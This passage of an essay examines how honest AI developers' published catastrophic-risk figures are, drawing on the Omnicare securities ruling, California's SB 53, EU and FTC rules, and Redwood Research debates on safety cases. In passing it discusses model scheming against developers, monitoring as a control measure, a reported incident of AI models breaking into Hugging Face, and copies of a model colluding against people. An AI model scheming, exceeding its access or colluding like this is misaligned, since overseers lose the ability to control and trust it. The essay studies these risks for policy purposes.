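The Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading American decision on what a company asserts when it states a belief. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, filed the required registration statement, in which it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. Investors can sue over an untrue statement of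 fact in a registration statement, or over an omission that makes a statement misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it, so a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. The Court made an exception for an insincere opinion that happens to be correct. This exception would be hard to apply to a probability, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that an estimate of 0.1% was correct.

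A sincere opinion can still mislead investors if it has a weaker basis than they would expect. In the Court's example, the statement "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But the company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

A more precise statement also suggests that the speaker did more research. According to Kagan, a chief executive who believes that the company has 1.3 million televisions in its warehouse seems to have investigated more carefully than one who believes that it has enough to meet demand. Goemans and colleagues had a similar worry when they decided against a numerical threshold. A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or how tentative the opinion is.

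Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the Court about sincerity but thought it expected too much of people who state opinions. He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. By that reasoning, a developer that honestly considered a quick risk model adequate would not have misled anyone. For the majority, a reasonable reader's expectations matter, and the reader may take the industry's customs into account. AI developers have no settled custom for how much work should go into a risk figure, so it is hard to say what a reasonable reader would expect.

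If our developer writes "we believe the risk is 1 in 10,000" when all the engineers who built the risk model say 1 in 200, the developer is like the company that ignored its lawyers. If only one engineer in seven disagrees, that engineer is like the junior lawyer, and the developer probably doesn't have to mention the disagreement.

The junior-lawyer rule doesn't work well for small probabilities. Suppose six engineers put the risk at 0.01% and a seventh puts it at 5%. Someone who gives the seventh engineer's opinion only 2% of the weight, and the other six a combined 98%, gets an overall risk of about 0.11%, above the 0.1% the developer announced. Readers of a risk figure therefore need to know about a lone dissenter, even when investors might not.

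The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The decision is about registration statements, so it doesn't directly govern a risk report on a company's website. But Kagan drew on the general law of misrepresentation, and her reasoning is a good guide to what readers can fairly expect.

### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of certain kinds of incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the law's text.

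The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Sincerity alone is therefore not a defence. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" were probably sincere, but an exemption like this would not have protected them if their belief was unreasonable.

When large developers release a new frontier model, they also have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. If they redact anything, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But they don't have to give a probability. It is much harder to prove that "low" is false than to prove that "below 0.1%" is false, so a developer worried about the ban has a reason to stay vague.

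The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, which is modest for companies of this size. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exemption among the amendments that lowered the maximum from $10 million.

In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Most categories of incident that developers must report require actual harm, such as an injury.

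In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public and endangered it by knowingly developing and testing advanced AI models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of deceptive safety claims. The case could test what a court expects of a company that tells the public its AI is safe.

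New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. These state laws may not last, because in September US senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe AI models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

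The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to asking for a probability. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is, in words, scores or numbers. They also set criteria in advance for what risk they will accept, with a safety margin that reflects the limits of their assessment. The margin in effect allows for doubt about the risk model, but signatories don't have to express that doubt as a probability. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI or give misleading answers to its requests for information.

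The US Federal Trade Commission has no special law for AI risk, but it can act against deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands for information don't establish that anyone deceived the public. The commission's long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the commission applied this policy to "below 0.1%", the developer would have to show what evidence it had when it published the figure.

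### Would a developer stop if it couldn't make the case?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that companies will act on such thresholds. What he calls high-assurance safety cases could be audited by others and might have to show that a company's total existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. If each release carried a 0.1% risk, the company would exceed that limit with its third release. In early 2025, he gave companies less than a 20% chance of making such cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, if they built it within four years.

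One obstacle is security, because a company would probably have to stop the most capable governments from stealing its AI model. Another is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Greenblatt thought that even if the evidence looked very favourable, he might only get the probability of scheming down to about 3%. The company would then need other safeguards to cut the danger by a factor of about 12. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that monitoring and restricting the model could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost the company could bear.

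Greenblatt also points out that an 80% chance of safety is much easier to achieve than being highly confident of safety in 80% of possible situations, because a developer's model may well be harmless even if the developer can't tell. So if a developer fails to produce a safety case, readers can conclude only that it can't justify the required confidence, not that it believes the model is dangerous.

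He thought companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year. A company that stopped for years would fall behind less careful competitors and lose the chance to reduce the risks those competitors create, so he would often agree with a responsible company's decision to continue. If he is right that companies would continue at that level of risk, readers can infer very little from a release about how small the company thinks the risk is.

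OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026, so companies will accept some delay for safety. But Greenblatt had expected short delays, and they don't show that a company would stop for years.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, objects to the comparison with other industries. Engineers who write a safety case for an aircraft work with a very complicated machine whose parts they understand. An AI system may have only a few parts, but the most important is a model that nobody understands well and that might be working against its developers. In a discussion of his argument, someone suggested that a better comparison is an organisation protecting itself from a dishonest employee. Such an organisation usually limits what any one employee can do, rather than relying only on a calculated probability that an employee is a spy.

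Shlegeris later accepted that a developer could in theory write a safety case that doesn't have to treat the AI model as an adversary. The developer would first have to show that the model isn't one, which is the hard part.

Advocates of safety cases reply that this difficulty is a reason to do more alignment research. They say the public should be alarmed if developers can't be as confident about a powerful AI system as engineers are about a single aeroplane. They also argue that a company that can't release a product without a convincing case has a strong reason to pay for safety research. Buhl and colleagues add that safety cases can change with the technology and put responsibility on the developer, which knows the system best. They acknowledge that fixed rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Critics also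 worry that a regulator with so much freedom to decide what counts as adequate could give in to political pressure.

Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from researchers thinking more clearly. Working on them made him consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. For example, one copy of an AI model might turn against people and then persuade the other copies to do the same. But Clymer thinks risk reports are a better format for now, because they are less work and companies only have to report the risks they see, not persuade anyone that the system is safe.

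### Publishing the evidence instead

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra works at METR but gives her own view. She argues that the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

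With detailed evidence, she argues, a company could test a competitor's safety method on its own AI models. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, who might be careless or too friendly with the company, which is hard to do from a verdict alone. Some secrecy would remain. For example, METR described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but didn't publish its prompts or code.

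Cotra is right that verifying a vague claim achieves little. Stating a number wouldn't fully solve this, because nobody can directly check "below 0.1%" either. But if the developer publishes enough evidence, readers can estimate the probability themselves and depend less on the developer's honesty.

But readers can't tell from the evidence alone what the developer believes. Suppose outside scientists read everything a developer has published and put the risk at about 1%, while the developer's staff put it at 0.05%. The staff may have seen reassuring evidence that the company redacted, or they may be too optimistic about their own work. The scientists won't know to ask which it is unless the developer has published its estimate as well as its evidence.
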